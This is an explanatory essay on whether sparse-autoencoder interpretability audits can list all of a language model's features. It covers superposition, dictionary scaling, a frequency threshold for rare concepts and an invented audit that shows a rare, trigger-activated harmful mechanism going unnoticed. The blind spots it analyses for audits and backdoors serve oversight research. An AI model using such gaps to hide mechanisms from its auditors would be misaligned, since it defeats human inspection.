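# How complete can a model audit be? Listing a network's features and finding its rare mechanisms

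## Features, sparse autoencoders and the idea of listing them all

An interpretability audit is an inspection of a trained neural network's internals. The auditor records the numbers the network computes as it runs, separates them into parts a person can understand, and lists which parts produce which behaviour. If the list were complete, the auditor could check it and conclude that the model has no mechanism for deceiving its users, or for some other harm that nobody had thought to test for. Researchers call this plan *enumerative safety*. It depends on knowing that the list is complete, and researchers disagree about how far anyone can know that.

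Audits of this kind exist because nobody writes the program that a language model runs. Engineers choose a design and a training procedure, and training adjusts billions of numbers, the weights, until the model predicts text well. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) describe in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, researchers have every weight, can repeat every run exactly and can alter any step of the computation, but they still do not know how the model does most tasks.

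### Activations, features and superposition

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the network produces a row of numbers called activations. In Pythia-70M, a small open model popular with researchers, the row that passes from layer to layer has 512 numbers. We can treat this row as a point in a 512-dimensional space, or as an arrow from the origin to that point.

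One way to analyse the row is to look at its numbers one at a time. In some layers, researchers call each position in the row a neuron. Some neurons in image models respond to one recognisable thing, such as a curve or a dog's snout. According to *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, such neurons seem to be rare in large language models. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things.

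Interpretability researchers therefore work with another unit. A *feature* is a property of the input, or of the model's own processing, that the network represents, and it usually corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. A well-known example comes from word embeddings, the vectors that stand for single words: subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a point near "queen", as though one direction stood for gender and another for royalty. If features are directions, an activation vector x is a weighted sum of them:

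x = a₁g₁ + a₂g₂ + a₃g₃ + …

The vector g₁ is the direction of the first feature and the number a₁ is the strength with which that feature is present at this token, and likewise for the other features. At any one token nearly all the strengths are zero, since most features are irrelevant to it, as features for dog breeds are in a sentence about tax law. The definition of a feature is less settled than the formula suggests. Elhage and colleagues weigh three definitions and lean towards defining a feature as a property to which any sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, but they advise against settling on that definition too early.

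A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to each other. A network can store more features than that by using overlapping directions, which is called *superposition*. Elhage and colleagues produced it in a very small network that takes in five numbers, each standing for one feature, compresses them to two and is trained to restore the five. When the features were always present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, spread out like the points of a pentagon.

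The pentagon works because the network can usually filter out the overlap between features. Neighbouring points lie 72 degrees apart, so if one feature is present at strength 1, the network also gets a reading of about 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) on each of its two neighbours and about −0.81 on each of the two features further round. Researchers call these false readings interference. The network's last step is a ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. It removes the −0.81 readings, and subtracting a small constant beforehand can remove the 0.31 ones. Errors can still occur when several features are present together, but this seldom happens if each is rare.

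The trade-off improves in larger spaces, because the number of directions at *nearly* right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues warn that it is very unclear how much of the toy network's behaviour carries over to real networks, but they argue that something similar must happen there. Language models contain information about people with only a modest public presence, including several of these researchers, whose names presumably appear in far fewer than one token in a million. There are probably more such people than the models have neurons.

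A network produces behaviour by computing with its features. A *mechanism* is a part of that computation that produces some behaviour, and a *circuit* is a mechanism described as a set of features and the weights that connect them. The toy paper uses the absolute value function as a simple example, which turns −3 into 3 and leaves 3 as it is. Two neurons can compute it for one feature. One carries the input when it is positive, the other carries it with the sign reversed when it is negative, and the output adds the two. At two neurons per feature, 40 neurons can serve 20 features. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 40 neurons to compute the function for 100 features. As the features became rarer, the neurons served more of them, until in the sparsest setting every neuron served many. So a network can compute in superposition as well as store features in it, and an auditor who looks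 at one neuron may be seeing fragments of a dozen mechanisms.

### Sparse autoencoders

If every activation is a sum of a few directions out of a large unknown set, one can try to recover the set from examples. Mathematicians know this problem as sparse dictionary learning. The usual tool for it in interpretability is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small second network trained on the activations of the first. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, give one of the simplest versions. They run the language model on a large body of text and save the activations. For each saved vector x, the first half of the SAE, the encoder, computes

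c = ReLU(Mx + b)

If x has d numbers, M is a table of weights with d columns and R·d rows, where the researcher chooses R. With R = 2 and the 512 dimensions of Pythia-70M, M has 1,024 rows. The vector b holds one adjustable constant for each row. The result c is a list of 1,024 coefficients, none of them negative. The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the activation from these coefficients:

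x̂ = Mᵀc = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + c₃f₃ + …

Each f is one row of M, read as a direction, and x̂ is the reconstruction. (Mᵀ is M with rows and columns exchanged. Later designs often give the decoder a matrix of its own.) Training adjusts M and b so as to make the following loss small on average:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

The term ‖x − x̂‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the activation and its reconstruction. The term ‖c‖₁ is the sum of the coefficients, and α, also chosen by the researcher, sets the weight of that sum. This sparsity penalty favors reconstructions that use few directions at once. Making the rows of M very long and the coefficients very small would also reduce the penalty, without using fewer directions, so Cunningham and colleagues fix every row at length 1.

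Minimizing the loss should find the model's features, and not some arbitrary set of directions, because the loss is lower when the dictionary's entries match the directions in which activations often point. Suppose the model often produces a two-dimensional activation of length 1 that points halfway between the two axes. A dictionary that contains this diagonal direction rebuilds the activation with one coefficient of 1, at a penalty of α. A dictionary that contains only the two axes rebuilds it just as well, but needs two coefficients of 0.71, at a penalty of 1.41α.

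The whole list of directions is the *dictionary*, and each entry in it is a *latent*. A latent is live if it fires (has a coefficient above zero) somewhere in the test data, and dead if it never does. Latents belong to the SAE, while features belong to the model. Cunningham and colleagues hope that for any feature g of the network there is a latent f with f ≈ g. The loss doesn't test this, because it measures only how well the SAE rebuilds the activations in its training data.

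A new latent has no name, so someone has to read the texts on which it fires and propose one. Cunningham and colleagues used GPT-4, which wrote a description of each latent and then used it to predict where the latent would fire on other text. The description's score was the correlation between these predictions and the latent's actual activations. On average, latents scored higher than neurons or the directions that older statistical methods produce, though the advantage shrank in later layers and almost disappeared in the last. Scores varied even among the first five latents of one dictionary, where the description "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19 and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11. Other latents had a clear, narrow role. One fired almost only on apostrophes, and deleting it from the activations chiefly lowered the probability the model gave to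 a following "s". It did not fire on all apostrophes, and the dictionary had one separate latent for those in words like "I'll" and another for "don't".

Anthropic published a similar result in October 2023. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues) extracted many interpretable features from a one-layer language model. Within a year, Anthropic researchers had trained a dictionary of 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model.

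### Enumerative safety

Elhage and colleagues proposed using such a dictionary as a safety check in 2022, before the dictionaries existed. They wanted grounds for confidence that a model will never deliberately deceive or manipulate anyone, and they saw no established way to get them. They thought the most promising tool would be the ability to identify every feature and go through the whole set, which would give researchers a "universal quantifier over the fundamental units of neural network computation". A universal quantifier is the "for all" of logic. Ordinary tests support statements only about the inputs that someone tried, while a complete list of features would support statements about everything the model can represent. From there, they thought, researchers could make progress towards saying that certain types of circuit do not exist. The list would also help against "unknown unknowns",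 because its contents would not depend on which dangers the auditor had thought of.

Chris Olah, who co-wrote the paper, returned to the idea the following year in his essay *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023). Machine learning normally deals with averages over a known range of inputs, he writes, while a claim such as "this model will never lie" is about the worst case on inputs nobody has seen. He suggests that a complete set of features might offer "a hook to enumerate over". He calls the idea vague and highly speculative, and says there is a significant chance it won't work.

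The term "enumerative safety" seems to have first appeared in print in the toy paper's contributions statement, which credits Nelson Elhage with recognising the idea's potential importance and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, with articulating it further. Later critics work from a definition by Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind. As Segerie (2023) reports it in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, the idea is to enumerate all of a model's features and inspect them for any that relate to dangerous capabilities or intentions.

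Superposition makes the plan hard. In a network without it, features would coincide with neurons, so counting the neurons would count the features. Elhage and colleagues could remove superposition from their toy networks by adding a penalty on the activations during training, but the networks lost some accuracy. They expected the loss to be large in a large language model. An SAE instead leaves the model as it is and recovers the feature directions after training. Elhage and colleagues note that with this approach it is no longer easy to know how many features there are to list.

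Reduced to its skeleton, the argument for enumerative safety has two premises:

- Coverage: every feature of the model is on the list.
- Judgement: nothing on the list is dangerous.

It follows that no feature of the model is dangerous. The logic is sound, but either premise can fail without the other. An auditor could misjudge an entry in a complete list, or judge every entry correctly but miss some features. A second auditor can re-examine a misjudged entry but not a missing one. Most of the work on completeness therefore concerns coverage. The judgement premise still comes first here, because if it fails for every possible list, there is little point in completing one.

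### Whether danger shows in a single feature

Segerie thinks it does fail, and calls the strategy "doomed from the start". He argues that a feature is neither good nor bad in itself, just as the danger of single atoms doesn't predict the danger of the molecules they form. If an auditor finds a channel in layer 53 that responds to guns, the model may be dangerous, or it may just recognise guns, as a filter for violent images must. He says safety researchers worry about abilities of the system as a whole, such as writing code, hacking, flattering users and situational awareness. Situational awareness would probably draw on features for the date, geographical position and what the current users need. Each of these features is harmless, and removing them would make the model less competitive.

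Some entries are hard to judge because nobody can tell what they mean on their own. In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith (2024), who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind and uses SAEs in his own research, gives the example of a counter in a program that repeats a step several times. The counter has a definite role, but it represents nothing in the program's input or output, and one has to understand the program to understand the counter. A neural network may well contain such internal variables. Labels can also mislead by being too specific. *The Story So Far*, an overview on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a feature that researchers had taken to mean "God" but that might activate on any awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to religion.

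Elhage and colleagues had already conceded Segerie's main point. In footnote 18, attached to their sentence about the universal quantifier, they write that a complete list would make it easy to show that a model has no "deceptive behavior" feature, but that this "isn't quite what we want". Any model that needs to represent the world will represent unsavoury behaviour too. A model that can follow a spy novel, for example, has to represent deceit. They then propose a subtler claim, for instance that "all 'deceptive behavior' features do not participate in circuits X, Y and Z". Under such a claim, the model could have a deceit feature that it uses to read novels, as long as that feature isn't involved in composing the model's answers about itself.

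This answers the gun objection and partly answers the one about atoms. The auditor no longer has to judge whether any feature is dangerous, only to establish what it leads to. In discussing Olah's essay, Segerie considers a version of this plan based on circuits and dismisses it as enumerative safety again. That seems too quick, because a circuit describes a combination, and his comparison with chemistry is if anything an argument for studying molecules. Two of his other objections hold up better. First, a harmful circuit may consist entirely of innocuous parts, such as the date, the location and the users' needs. A claim about "deceptive behavior" features does not cover such a circuit, so the auditor has to recognise the circuit itself as harmful. Second, part of what a system does may lie outside the network. A model that looks up a recipe in a book and follows the instructions has no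 feature or circuit that contains the recipe.

Moving to circuits also has drawbacks, the largest being the number of possible combinations. A dictionary with n latents allows n(n−1)/2 pairs and roughly n³/6 triples. For 12 million latents that makes about 7 × 10¹³ pairs and 3 × 10²⁰ triples, and a circuit may well have more than three parts. Nearly all of these combinations do nothing, because the features never occur together or the weights between them are close to zero. A sensible auditor would start from a suspicious feature and follow only its strong connections. This greatly reduces the search, but someone has to choose the threshold for a strong connection, and the audit misses anything that runs through weaker ones.

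Tracing even one circuit is laborious. Segerie points to a well-known study of GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, which explains why the model completes a sentence with "Mary" and not with "John". The study covers a single token and does not explain why the model was considering those two names at all. In another project, researchers working on a network of only two layers refined their hypothesis four times and recovered 86 per cent of the model's performance. A commenter on Segerie's post estimated that an explanation of all the parts might be at most a thousand times shorter than the model, so a model with a trillion weights would need at least 100 million words, or some 200,000 pages. Olah hopes that structure among the features will make such quantities manageable. Features often come in families, such as "token X in language Y", and an auditor who understands the family need not study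 every member. He had only a few examples for language models, since superposition hides the structure he expects to find.

The claim in the footnote is also less attractive than the original idea, because "circuits X, Y and Z" are circuits the auditor has named in advance. A claim about them is useful, but it does not cover harms that nobody had thought of. To cover those, the auditor would have to claim that *no* circuit does anything harmful, which requires a complete list of circuits as well as features. The judgement premise can therefore be repaired, but the repair makes the coverage premise harder to satisfy. Nanda himself has moved to a more modest aim. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he describes a portfolio of different methods that each try to add some confidence.

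### What a claim of completeness has to specify

The coverage premise is that the list is complete, but "complete" has no definite meaning until the auditor specifies a unit, a range of inputs and a tolerance.

A claim that a list of features is complete has to say which units it counts, as an example from Smith shows. In it, a model represents coloured shapes by colour and by shape separately, with three possible values for each, so it has six features. A large enough SAE might instead learn nine latents, one for each combination, such as a red circle. Both lists account for every coloured shape, but the list of nine contains none of the model's own six units. Similarly, the three apostrophe latents in the dictionary of Cunningham and colleagues could be three features or three pieces of one. At the extreme, as Smith notes with credit to Leo Gao, an SAE could devote one latent to every example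 in its data, which would leave nothing out but also explain nothing. Telling whether a dictionary's entries are the model's own units is a separate problem. For a safety audit, the natural unit is the mechanism, since mechanisms produce the behaviour. *Coverage* is then the share of a model's mechanisms that the audit's list contains.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define an explanation's faithfulness relative to a stated distribution of data, as the extent to which the activations it gives at each layer match the model's own on inputs from that distribution. An explanation can therefore be faithful on English news and fail on computer code. Elhage and colleagues ask for explanations that hold across the full distribution and outside it. In practice, the auditor has only an *audit sample*, the text on which they run the model and record its activations. A mechanism that is never active on that text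 leaves no activations to explain.

An audit needs a tolerance because the SAE loss itself produces error. Suppose the dictionary is perfect and a token contains just one feature, at strength a. If the SAE gives it a coefficient c, the loss is (a − c)² + αc. This is smallest at c = a − α/2, so the reconstruction always falls short by α/2, and a feature weaker than α/2 gets a coefficient of zero. A smaller α reduces the shortfall but lets more latents fire at once, which makes each harder to interpret. Some error therefore always remains, and the auditor has to say how much is acceptable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that one can only interpret a network at a given scale of precision, and they add that one must also name the measure of precision. Both choices depend on what the explanation is for. Someone who wants to steer a model roughly can accept an error that would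 be too large for a guarantee about a critical system.

Another commenter under Segerie's post suggested, as a deliberately simple example, that checking a random 95 per cent of a model's features would give something like a 95 per cent guarantee. If the model has one dangerous feature, a random sample of that size does have a 95 per cent chance of including it. But a dictionary is not a random sample. Training lowers the average loss most by finding directions that occur often and strongly, so the features it misses will tend to be rare or faint. A dangerous mechanism that had escaped notice in ordinary testing would probably be rare too, so a dictionary that covers 95 per cent of the features probably has a lower than 95 per cent chance of including it.

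### An invented audit

The figures in this example are round numbers and don't describe a real model. An auditor has trained an SAE on a large language model, and the resulting dictionary has 12 million live latents. Labeling them by hand at one minute each would take one person 200,000 hours, or about a hundred working years, so another model writes most of the labels. The audit sample is 10⁹ (one billion) tokens of text. Once released, the audited model will process 10¹² tokens a day, a thousand times the audit sample.

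The model also contains one harmful mechanism, which the auditor does not know about. It fires on one token in 10¹⁰, which makes it ten thousand times rarer than a feature found on one token in a million. If we assume, generously, that the audit sample resembles the text the model will meet after release and that the firings are independent of each other, the mechanism will fire about 100 times a day in use. The expected number of firings in the audit sample is 0.1, and the probability of none is (1 − 10⁻¹⁰) raised to the power 10⁹, or about 90 per cent. In the other 10 per cent of such audits, the mechanism nearly always fires exactly once, so the auditor's evidence for it is one token in a billion.

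## Building the list: dictionary size, training data and rare concepts

That single token helps the auditor only if the dictionary has a latent for the harmful mechanism. That depends on four choices the auditor makes when building the SAE: which layer to record, how many latents to allow, which text to run through the model, and how much compute to use. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) describe how they made these choices for Claude 3 Sonnet and checked what their dictionaries had missed.

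### Layer, size, text and compute

Templeton and colleagues recorded the model's residual stream only at the middle layer. The residual stream is the row of numbers that passes from layer to layer, with each layer adding its own output. It is smaller than the row of neurons inside a layer, so an SAE takes less compute to train on it, and the researchers expected to find abstract features about halfway through the model. They also believe that large models spread many features over several layers, and the residual stream combines the parts that earlier layers have produced. A recording at the middle layer still lacks the parts that later layers add, and it misses anything the model computes entirely in its second half. A complete list of the middle layer's features could therefore omit some of the model's mechanisms.

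The SAE's training text resembled part of the data Anthropic had used to train the model, but it contained no images and no conversations in the format people use with Claude. Some latents still responded to kinds of input missing from that text. For example, the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge also fired on pictures of the bridge. This is encouraging for concepts that are common in text. It is weaker evidence about a mechanism that operates only in conversations with users, because the SAE had no examples of it to learn from.

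The compute needed to train an SAE grows with the number of latents multiplied by the amount of text. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs of many sizes to find the best balance between the two for each amount of compute. The loss fell steadily as compute increased, and the best number of latents rose somewhat faster than the best amount of text. They used these trends to plan the largest of their three dictionaries.

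| Latents in the dictionary | Share dead | Live latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 million | 2% | about 1 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | about 12 million |

The researchers counted a latent as dead if it did not activate over a sample of 10 million tokens. The largest dictionary had 32 times as many latents as the smallest, but only about 11 times as many live ones. They expected better training methods to reduce the number of dead latents.

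The test for dead latents poorly suits an auditor looking for rare features. A latent that works perfectly but fires on one token in 100 million has a 90 per cent chance of staying silent over 10 million tokens. For a latent that represents the mechanism in the invented audit, the chance is 99.9 per cent. Either would probably count as dead, and an auditor who reads only the live latents would miss it. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) still applies the same cut-off to dictionaries of 131,072 latents. Most of the 22 million dead latents in the largest Sonnet dictionary are probably useless, but some may only fire rarely, and running the dictionary on much more text would help show which.

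### What the largest dictionary missed

Templeton and colleagues tested whether a dictionary had a latent for a concept by giving Claude 3 Sonnet a short phrase, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and recording the five latents that fired most strongly on the phrase's last token. The model then wrote an explanation of each latent, and a person judged whether any explanation gave the concept, or a part of it, as the most important thing the latent responds to. An explanation that mentioned mid-20th-century physicists "such as" Feynman failed, but one with "especially" in place of "such as" just passed.

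Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs when asked, and it could name dozens of streets in many of them. In the largest dictionary, the researchers found latents for only about 60 per cent of the boroughs.

The test would count a borough as missing if its latent came sixth, or if Sonnet described the latent badly, so the dictionary may cover a few more boroughs than the test found. Such errors are unlikely to explain all the missing boroughs, and the researchers concluded that their list was incomplete. The 60 per cent figure measures the dictionary's coverage of the boroughs, not of the model as a whole. The test needs an existing checklist, and nobody has one for everything a language model represents, so it can reveal gaps in a dictionary but can't show that the dictionary is complete.

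The two larger dictionaries contained new concepts. Both had a group of latents for earthquakes, for example, and the researchers found nothing similar in the corresponding part of the smallest dictionary. Other additions only split existing concepts more finely. The smallest dictionary had one latent for San Francisco, and the largest had eleven.

Some of the apparent improvement in such comparisons can also be due to chance. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) matches the latents of image SAEs to concepts that people had labelled in bird pictures. Even an untrained SAE scored steadily better as its dictionary grew from 128 to 4,096 latents, presumably because a longer list offers more chances of an accidental match. The borough test is less prone to this problem because it considers five latents per concept regardless of dictionary size.

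### The frequency rule

Templeton and colleagues then found that whether a concept had a latent was closely tied to how often it occurs in text. They used 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. The concepts' names are single words with few other meanings. They counted each name in text similar to the SAE's training data, which is a rough measure, since a search for the element "lead" also finds the verb. Elements mentioned often in that text nearly always had a latent, while those mentioned rarely or never did not.

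Each larger dictionary included rarer concepts, and the frequency at which a concept had an even chance of its own latent was similar in all four categories. In all three dictionaries it was slightly below one over the number of live latents:

frequency for an even chance ≈ 1 / (number of live latents)

With 12 million live latents, the threshold for a concept to get a latent is about one occurrence in 12 million tokens. When adjusted for the number of live latents, the results from all three dictionaries fell on roughly the same S-shaped curve, so a concept somewhat below the threshold may still have a latent, and a concept somewhat above it may not.

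They offer Zipf's law as a speculative explanation. Under this common pattern, the *n*th most frequent item is about 1/*n* as frequent as the first. If an SAE with N live latents learned roughly the N most frequent features, the rarest of them would have a frequency proportional to 1/N.

A dictionary may represent a concept without giving it its own latent. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which a latent for large non-capital cities and another for New York State would identify in combination. Some of the missing boroughs may have been covered in this way. This helps the SAE reconstruct the activations, but it helps an auditor less, because the auditor would have to notice that two ordinary latents represent a particular concept when they fire together.

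It is also unclear whether a concept's frequency matters in the SAE's training text or in the model's. The two texts were very similar, so a concept that was rare in one was rare in the other. An auditor can supply more examples if the SAE had too few, but they will not produce a latent if the model never formed a distinct feature for the concept. One case in the bird study suggests that the SAE's data matters. The SAE had no latent for purple underparts, which the paper attributes to how few pictures showed them.

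In the invented audit, the harmful mechanism fires on one token in 10¹⁰. Suppose it has its own feature, such as one that recognises the specific input that triggers it. By the frequency rule, the auditor would need about 10¹⁰ live latents for an even chance of finding that feature in the dictionary. The dictionary has 12 million, so it is about 800 times too small. If 65 per cent of the latents were dead, as in the largest Sonnet dictionary, the SAE would need nearly 3 × 10¹⁰ in all.

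It would also need more text. Templeton and colleagues reason that if an SAE needs a fixed number of examples of each feature, the amount of text must grow in proportion to the number of features. With 800 times as many latents and 800 times as much text, training would take 640,000 times as much computing. If the SAE needed 1,000 examples of each feature, it would have to train on 10¹³ tokens, as much text as the audited model will process in its first ten days of use.

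This is a long extrapolation. The rule comes from dictionaries with 1 million to 12 million live latents and from the names of everyday things, and it may not hold for hidden mechanisms. Templeton and colleagues themselves extend the rule beyond that range, and expect to need about a billion live latents for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" gives no estimate of how many features Claude 3 Sonnet has, and no way to tell when all of them have been found. It says the features found so far are quite likely "orders of magnitude short" of the full number. It expects that finding all the features in all the layers with existing methods would take much more computing than training the model did. The paper calls this untenable and says the field must find far more efficient algorithms. It suggests dividing the sparse autoencoder into parts and using only some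 of them for each token, as "mixture of experts" language models do, or finding ways to learn rare features from fewer examples.

### Dictionaries since 2024

Even much smaller dictionaries take a lot of computing when they cover a whole model. Google DeepMind (2024) reported that Gemma Scope, its first open collection of SAEs, took about 15 per cent as much computing as training Gemma 2 9B, one of the models it covers. The stored activations filled about 20 pebibytes (22 million gigabytes).

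Its successor, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), covers more layers and more models, but its individual dictionaries are much smaller than Anthropic's largest. It includes SAEs for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, the largest of which has 27 billion weights. For most layers, the dictionaries have about 16,000 or 256,000 latents. Four depths in each model also have dictionaries of 1 million latents, for the residual stream only. If the frequency rule holds for Gemma, a dictionary of that size would have an even chance of including a concept that occurs about once in a million tokens. The largest Sonnet dictionary had an even chance of including concepts about twelve times rarer.

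The larger change was in what the dictionaries cover. Gemma Scope 2 includes dictionaries that span several layers at once, which can recover features that a model spreads over them. In a straightforward design, the computation these dictionaries need grows with the square of the number of layers. McDougall and colleagues used a more efficient method, for which the growth is close to proportional to the number of layers, but they still built versions that cover every layer only for the two smallest models. They also trained their SAEs further on conversations, using real users' prompts from public collections and replies written by the Gemma models. A mechanism that operates only in conversation therefore has some chance of appearing in the training data, which it did not have in the data used for Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionaries.

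*Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides layer-by-layer SAEs for Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, Alibaba's open model families. According to Alibaba Cloud, the release covers seven models, and the SAEs were trained on half a billion tokens from the models' own pretraining data. In that much text, the mechanism in the invented audit would fire 0.05 times on average.

McDougall and colleagues still list how much SAEs miss, and how much that matters in practice, as an open problem. They are also less excited about research into new SAE designs than about applying SAEs to real tasks.

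### Choosing the text

If an SAE misses a concept because its training text rarely mentions it, the auditor can train the SAE on text that mentions the concept more often. *Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024) calls the result a specialised SAE. The researchers start with a small sample of text on the subject, search the model's pretraining data for similar passages, and continue training an ordinary SAE on those passages.

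For physics, the researchers started with 9,200 tokens from scientific papers and used them to retrieve 13.9 million tokens from a large collection of web pages. Their SAE had 16,384 latents and worked on one layer of a small Gemma model. The experiments took less than 12 hours on four GPUs. Searching by meaning gave better results than searching by keywords, especially on physics questions and answers, which look different from papers. Training repeatedly on the original sample made the SAE worse on such unfamiliar text.

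To check whether the SAE had learned rarer concepts, they listed the ten tokens that each latent promotes most strongly, grouped tokens by frequency, and counted how many in each group appeared on at least one list. The specialised SAE covered a significantly larger share of the rare tokens than an SAE given the same extra training on general web text. Both SAEs used the same language model, so at least part of the frequency effect must come from the SAE's own training text. This is encouraging for auditors, but many concepts, including most of those an auditor would worry about, have no token of their own.

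Even in text about one subject, some concepts are much rarer than others, and the usual training loss is an average that gives them little weight. Muhamed and colleagues therefore also tried a *tilted* loss:

L(t) = (1/t) · log[(e^(tL₁) + e^(tL₂) + … + e^(tLₙ)) / n]

Here L₁ to Lₙ are the ordinary SAE losses on n examples, and the researcher chooses t. When t is close to zero, the formula gives the ordinary average. When t is large, it approaches the largest single loss. For two examples with losses of 1 and 3, the average is 2, while t = 10 gives 2.93. A large t therefore makes training concentrate on the examples the SAE reconstructs worst, which are often rare. In a tiny model trained on children's stories, the tilted loss reduced the errors on rare tokens but slightly raised the average error. In the physics SAE, it also made latents fire more broadly, which makes them better for detecting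 a rare concept but worse for controlling it precisely.

Muhamed and colleagues also tested specialised SAEs on a classifier trained to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in its training data were men and all the nurses were women, so it relied heavily on gender. The researchers deleted the latents most responsible for this, then measured the classifier's accuracy on male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses separately. Accuracy for the worst of the four groups was 76.0 per cent with ordinary SAEs and 88.5 per cent with SAEs specialised using five example biographies. When they retrained the classifier afterwards, the gap shrank to 89.0 per cent with ordinary SAEs against 89.5 per cent with specialised ones.

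The specialised SAE kept its advantage when the researchers cut the SAEs from 32,768 latents to 4,096, which made the ordinary dictionary too small. With retraining, the figures were 57.1 per cent for the ordinary version and 88.5 per cent for the specialised one. An auditor looking for rare mechanisms also has too small a dictionary. But unlike the auditor, Muhamed and colleagues knew that the unwanted signal was gender, and they used biographies of all four groups to choose which latents to delete.

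In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) chose text about safety, which they regard as a domain of infrequent concepts. They trained SAEs with 20,480 latents on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, using questions and answers about politics, pornography, violence and terrorism. They then assembled 10,000 pairs of questions, each consisting of a question that contains a sensitive concept and a language model's rewrite that removes the concept but changes as little else as possible. A latent that fires on the originals but not on the rewrites probably represents the concept. A language model wrote explanations for the latents selected this way, and the published collection has 1,758 of them.

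The number of safety latents depended heavily on k, the number of coefficients these SAEs keep at each token. They keep the k largest and set the rest to zero. On the output of the neurons in layer 17, Weng and colleagues found 366 safety latents with k = 20, 1,160 with k = 200, 775 with k = 500 and 264 with k = 1,000. With k = 2,000 they found none, although that SAE rebuilt the activations most accurately. Their explanation is that safety concepts occupy a small part of the model's activation space, and that as more latents fire at once, fewer of them end up in that part. The residual stream at the same layer gave 505 safety latents with k = 200, fewer than half as many as the neurons' output. An auditor may therefore find no dangerous latents because of how the SAE was set up, even if the model has dangerous features.

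Both methods require the auditor to know which subject to examine. Muhamed and colleagues acknowledge that a specialised SAE can miss relevant concepts if the initial sample represents the subject poorly. Weng and colleagues criticise other safety approaches for relying on predefined tasks and therefore missing unseen risks, but they trained their own SAEs on text about four subjects they had chosen beforehand. That text would not help an auditor find a mechanism that inserts faults into computer code.

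Guessing the right subject would make a large difference in the invented audit. Suppose the harmful mechanism fires only in text about one subject, which accounts for one token in 100,000 of ordinary text. Within that subject, the mechanism fires on one token in 100,000. If the frequency rule also holds for specialised SAEs, which neither group tested, 100,000 live latents would be enough for an even chance that one represents the mechanism. A sample as large as the one for physics would contain about 139 firings, but none if the auditor guessed the wrong subject.

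An auditor who went through every subject in turn would not need to guess. Covering 100,000 subjects of this size would require 100,000 dictionaries of 100,000 latents each, again 10¹⁰ latents in total. This would take far less compute than a single dictionary of that size, because each token would pass only through the dictionary for its own subject, much as in the mixture-of-experts design that Templeton and colleagues suggested. But the auditor would still have to find text in which the mechanism fires, and such text may not exist if someone has trained the model to misbehave only when its input contains an arbitrary string of characters.

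## Measuring what the list leaves out

Without a complete list of a network's features, an auditor can't count the ones that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) misses. Researchers therefore usually measure how much of the network's activations the SAE leaves unexplained. They compare each activation with the SAE's reconstruction of it, or they replace the activation with the reconstruction and measure how much worse the model predicts text.

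### Unexplained variance and lost predictions

The *fraction of variance unexplained* (FVU) is the squared reconstruction error divided by the variance of the activations:

FVU = (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

Here x is the activation at one token, x̂ is its reconstruction and x̄ is the average activation over all tokens. The FVU is 0 if the SAE reconstructs every activation perfectly, and 1 if it returns the average activation at every token.

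FVU counts error equally in every direction, but a direction in which the activations vary little may affect the model's output far more than one in which they vary a lot. The other common measure accounts for this by recording how much the model's loss rises when researchers replace x with x̂ at one layer and let the later layers compute as usual. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.

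In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) applied this measure to OpenAI's GPT-4. They trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens, at a layer five-sixths of the way through the model, and kept dead latents to 7 per cent. A rise in loss is hard to judge on its own, so researchers often compare it with the rise from setting the whole activation to zero. On that scale, the GPT-4 dictionary recovered 98.2 per cent of the loss.

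Gao and colleagues consider this scale misleading, because a model with a zeroed activation predicts so badly that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. Suppose the loss is normally 2.0, rises to 12 with the activation zeroed, and rises to 2.2 with the reconstruction. The SAE has recovered 98 per cent, but a rise from 2.0 to 2.2 can be the difference between two generations of language models. They prefer to estimate how much compute it would take to train a model whose loss matches the loss with the reconstruction. For GPT-4, the match was a model trained with about 10 per cent of GPT-4's compute.

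Reconstruction error and the rise in loss often move together. When Gao and colleagues varied only the size of the dictionary, the rise in loss closely followed the reconstruction error, but this relation could break when they changed the number of active latents after training. The blog post *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026) reports that in a common setting, the residual stream at a middle layer, the explained share of the variance can improve with scale while the reconstruction preserves the model's behaviour less well. The post attributes this to growth in the activations' variance, the denominator of FVU.

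An SAE can also easily reach a low FVU with a useless dictionary. If it can use nearly as many latents per token as the activation has dimensions, it can reconstruct almost any activation. FVU figures are therefore comparable only between SAEs with a similar number of active latents per token.

### What the remainder consists of

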